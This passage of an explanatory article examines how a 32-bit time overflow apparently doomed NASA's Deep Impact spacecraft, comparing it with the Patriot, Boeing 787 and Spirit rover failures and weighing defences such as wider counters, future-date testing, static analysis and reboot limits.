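A full 32-bit clock would have been hard to include in a model. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a simple model checker might have to combine each one with every state of the rest of the system. Razermera Mamy warned that checks on large systems can easily run out of memory or time. Modellers therefore leave out details that seem irrelevant. *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking*, a NASA study of another spacecraft controller, found three anomalies with a simplified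 model but acknowledged that the model was only a partial specification.

Modelers often simplify by replacing the clock with an event such as "the deadline has passed". A model checker can then show that the software responds correctly whenever that event occurs, but not that the software will calculate the deadline correctly in 2013.

According to Barltrop and colleagues, engineers also analysed the design by working back from bad outcomes to possible causes, and forward from possible failures to their effects. Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the failure, and a date eight years after the planned end of the mission was easy to overlook.

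### Failures that a restart does not cure

Restarting is a standard response to a computer fault, but Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, judged that it would have cured only 4 of 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined these incidents, most of them in aerospace, and found that the software gave wrong output rather than none in 85 per cent. An earlier edition, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), found wrong output in 87 per cent of 47 incidents.

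These figures probably make rebooting look worse than it is, because a problem that a restart quickly fixes seldom becomes well known enough to enter such a collection. Prokop also calls the judgements about rebooting subjective. The figures are still a good reason not to rely on a restart alone.

Prokop's table omits Deep Impact. Prokop does not say why, but the study included only incidents with credible documentation, and JPL never officially confirmed the cause of the loss. If the diagnosis is right, Deep Impact would be another case in which a reboot could not fix the fault. Three other cases show why a restart's effect depends on what it clears.

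In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software measured time from its last start, and a small rounding error in converting that time grew steadily as the software ran. After about 100 hours, according to Prokop, the error had reached 0.34 seconds. The Scud, travelling at 1,676 metres per second, covered about 570 metres in that time. Restarting the battery every eight hours would have kept that distance below 50 metres.

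The Boeing 787 airliner had a counter that also started when the power came on. A directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2015), warned that the counter in its generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. All the units could then shut down together and cut off the aircraft's alternating current, which could cause a loss of control. The directive does not describe the counter's format, but a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second fits:

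2³¹ × 0.01 s = 21,474,836.48 s ≈ 248.6 days

Each 787 had six of these units. The extra units didn't protect against the overflow because all six ran the same software and could reach the limit at the same moment. Prokop calls this a common-cause failure. Deep Impact's spare computer probably had the same weakness.

The reboot loop on the Mars rover Spirit is the closest match to Deep Impact's. Restarting Spirit did not clear its flash memory, just as restarting Deep Impact would not have reset the date if its clock kept its value.

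| System | What caused the trouble | Effect of a restart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Timing error that grew with running time | Clears the error | Restart before the error grows large |
| Spirit, 2004 | Problem with flash memory | The fault returns | Start without the flash memory |
| Boeing 787, 2015 | Counter of time since power-on | Sets the counter to zero | Regular power-downs, then new software |
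| Deep Impact, 2013 | Date too large for a 32-bit time value | The fault returns if the clock keeps its value | None found in time |

### Possible defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a wider counter. One more bit would have postponed Deep Impact's overflow to March 2027, and 64 bits would have removed the problem for any conceivable mission. The extra 32 bits take up almost no computer memory. They matter more in data sent to Earth, because each time tag would have taken 3.2 seconds longer to send over Deep Impact's slowest link at Tempel 1, which carried 10 bits per second. But the spacecraft already had a 64-bit time stamp, according to the later scientific account. Widening the main clock would not have helped unless programmers also widened every copy made from it.

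Engineers could instead have tested the software with the clock set ahead. If the software misread every date after 11 August 2013, as A'Hearn said, running the fault protection with the clock set to any day in 2014 should have exposed the problem. A rollover that causes trouble for only a few seconds is harder to find, because the test has to run through the rollover itself.

Such a test mostly takes staff and simulator time. The simulator also needs the positions of the Sun and Earth on the new date. Before launch, these hours would have competed with preparations for the comet encounter. They would have been easier to find between 2005 and 2007, when the spacecraft was mostly dormant, although the project may have had fewer people by then.

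NASA now recommends more testing of abnormal conditions and more "test as you fly", which means running the real hardware as it will run in flight. Flight-like tests would not have exposed this fault if they had followed the mission as NASA then planned it. To catch it, engineers would have had to test a date far beyond the plan as an abnormal condition.

A static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, can flag every place where a program puts a 64-bit number into a 32-bit space, without anyone having to choose the right date to test. Many of these conversions are harmless, so engineers must spend time checking the warnings and may dismiss a real one because the number seems too small to cause trouble. In 2004 a programmer could correctly have said that the count would not overflow during the mission.

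In *Software is Infrastructure*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) show how easily such a limit can escape notice. They wrote almost identical programs in OCaml and Haskell to multiply together the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 30, the Haskell program gives the correct 33-digit answer, while the OCaml program gives a wrong 18-digit one without any error message. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed width on a given computer, and on a modern 64-bit machine they are large enough for every *n* up to 20. Someone who tested only those values would think the program was correct.

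A mathematical proof could rule out such errors, but Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that proofs appear to take a lot of time and skill. A proof for a time conversion would also need an assumption about the latest date the software must handle. If the engineers had assumed the mission would end in 2005, they could have proved the faulty conversion safe. The proof would still have been useful, because it would have recorded that assumption for the people who later extended the mission.

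A limit on repeated reboots would help even if nobody had found the fault beforehand. After several restarts in a short time, the computer could load a minimal program that ignores the date, points the solar array at the Sun and listens for commands. Engineers would have to write, store and test this second program. Prokop argues that a backup should have independently written requirements, because two programs built from the same requirements can share the same omissions. The limit could also halt normal work during a comet encounter, even if one more restart would have solved the problem.

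Deep Impact's design already included a similar safeguard, a limit on recovery attempts that Barltrop and colleagues call a "MaxRetry gate". If the computers were stuck in a loop, this limit did not stop it, and nobody has published the reason. Each reboot may have erased the count of earlier attempts, or the restarts may have come from a part of the system that the limit did not cover.

Each time NASA extended the mission, engineers had another chance to find the fault. But asking whether the software would last might not have changed the decision to fly on to Hartley 2. The counter would have used only 80 per cent of its range by the encounter in November 2010, so engineers could correctly have said yes. It would have been more useful to ask when each time value would run out, because the answer would have been on file for the next extension.

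Working out when the spacecraft's time values would overflow requires a list of them all, with the size, unit and starting date of each. Someone familiar with the code could then calculate the dates in minutes, though compiling the list might take much longer. The check became urgent after the Hartley 2 flyby, when the team was short of money but already aiming for an asteroid it might reach in 2020.

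If the team had known the date, it could have corrected the software in flight. The project approved an upload of new flight software six days after launch, according to NASA's log. Such a fault is manageable once people know about it, as the 787 shows. The first directive made airlines switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software within a year. The FAA estimated labour costs of $85 for each power-down and $425 for installing the generator software, so the installation cost as much as about twenty months of power-downs. Some aircraft also needed other software updates costing up to $1,360 in labour.

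*Software Non-conformance Levels and Fields*, part of NASA's current software handbook, lists "rejecting commands based on time roll-over" as an example of a catastrophic defect, the most serious of its five levels. It also says that projects should track unfixed defects and document their effects for operators. Tracking and documentation would have helped Deep Impact only if somebody had already found the fault.

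Reviewers using the handbook could disagree about the severity of a fault like this one. It classifies complete loss of a mission-critical asset as catastrophic, but harm to an extended mission's objectives as only moderate. A reviewer who expected the mission to end in 2005 might have rated the fault moderate, or seen no defect at all.

### Would Deep Impact have survived without fault protection?

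Two days after NASA announced the loss, Eggert wrote that if engineers "hadn't tried to prevent failure, Deep Impact would still be working". In a reply, Caine (2013) recalled a radar system whose fault protection had caused 95 per cent of its failures. The engineers fixed it by switching the protection off. Caine did not name the radar, and people can usually reach a broken radar to repair it, which they could not do with Deep Impact.

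Eggert was probably right about the immediate cause. If the team's diagnosis is correct, the computers would have kept running past 11 August had the fault-protection software not checked the date. It is much less certain that the spacecraft would have reached that day without any fault protection.

Deep Impact's known safe modes are mixed evidence. The spacecraft might well have survived the temperature alarms on launch day and in 2008 without help. The solar flare that blinded the star trackers in January 2005 was more serious. The software put the spacecraft into safe mode at about 11 p.m. California time, and according to the log, the team left the rest of the recovery until morning, when it would have a full crew.

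Even then, controllers might have rescued an unprotected spacecraft, because they were working with it every day. The star trackers might also have recovered by themselves once the flare faded. A similar problem would have been much more dangerous during the dormant period after Tempel 1, when months passed between checks.

Safe modes are also only part of fault protection. *Protecting Against Faults in JPL Spacecraft* (2007) lists computer faults, lost radio contact, unsafe temperatures and power overloads among the problems that JPL spacecraft must handle. Deep Impact's software may also have fixed small problems that the mission never reported publicly, so nobody can tell from the public reports how often it saved the spacecraft.

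The case for simpler fault protection is stronger than the case for none. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), one purpose of these systems is to eliminate single points of failure, where one fault can end a mission. Deep Impact's fault protection seems to have become a single point of failure itself, and every additional check adds code that can contain an error.

Controllers had switched off selected protective responses for the Tempel 1 encounter and could have done something similar in 2013. Had they known about the overflow, they might have disabled the faulty date check before 11 August and left the rest of the protection running.
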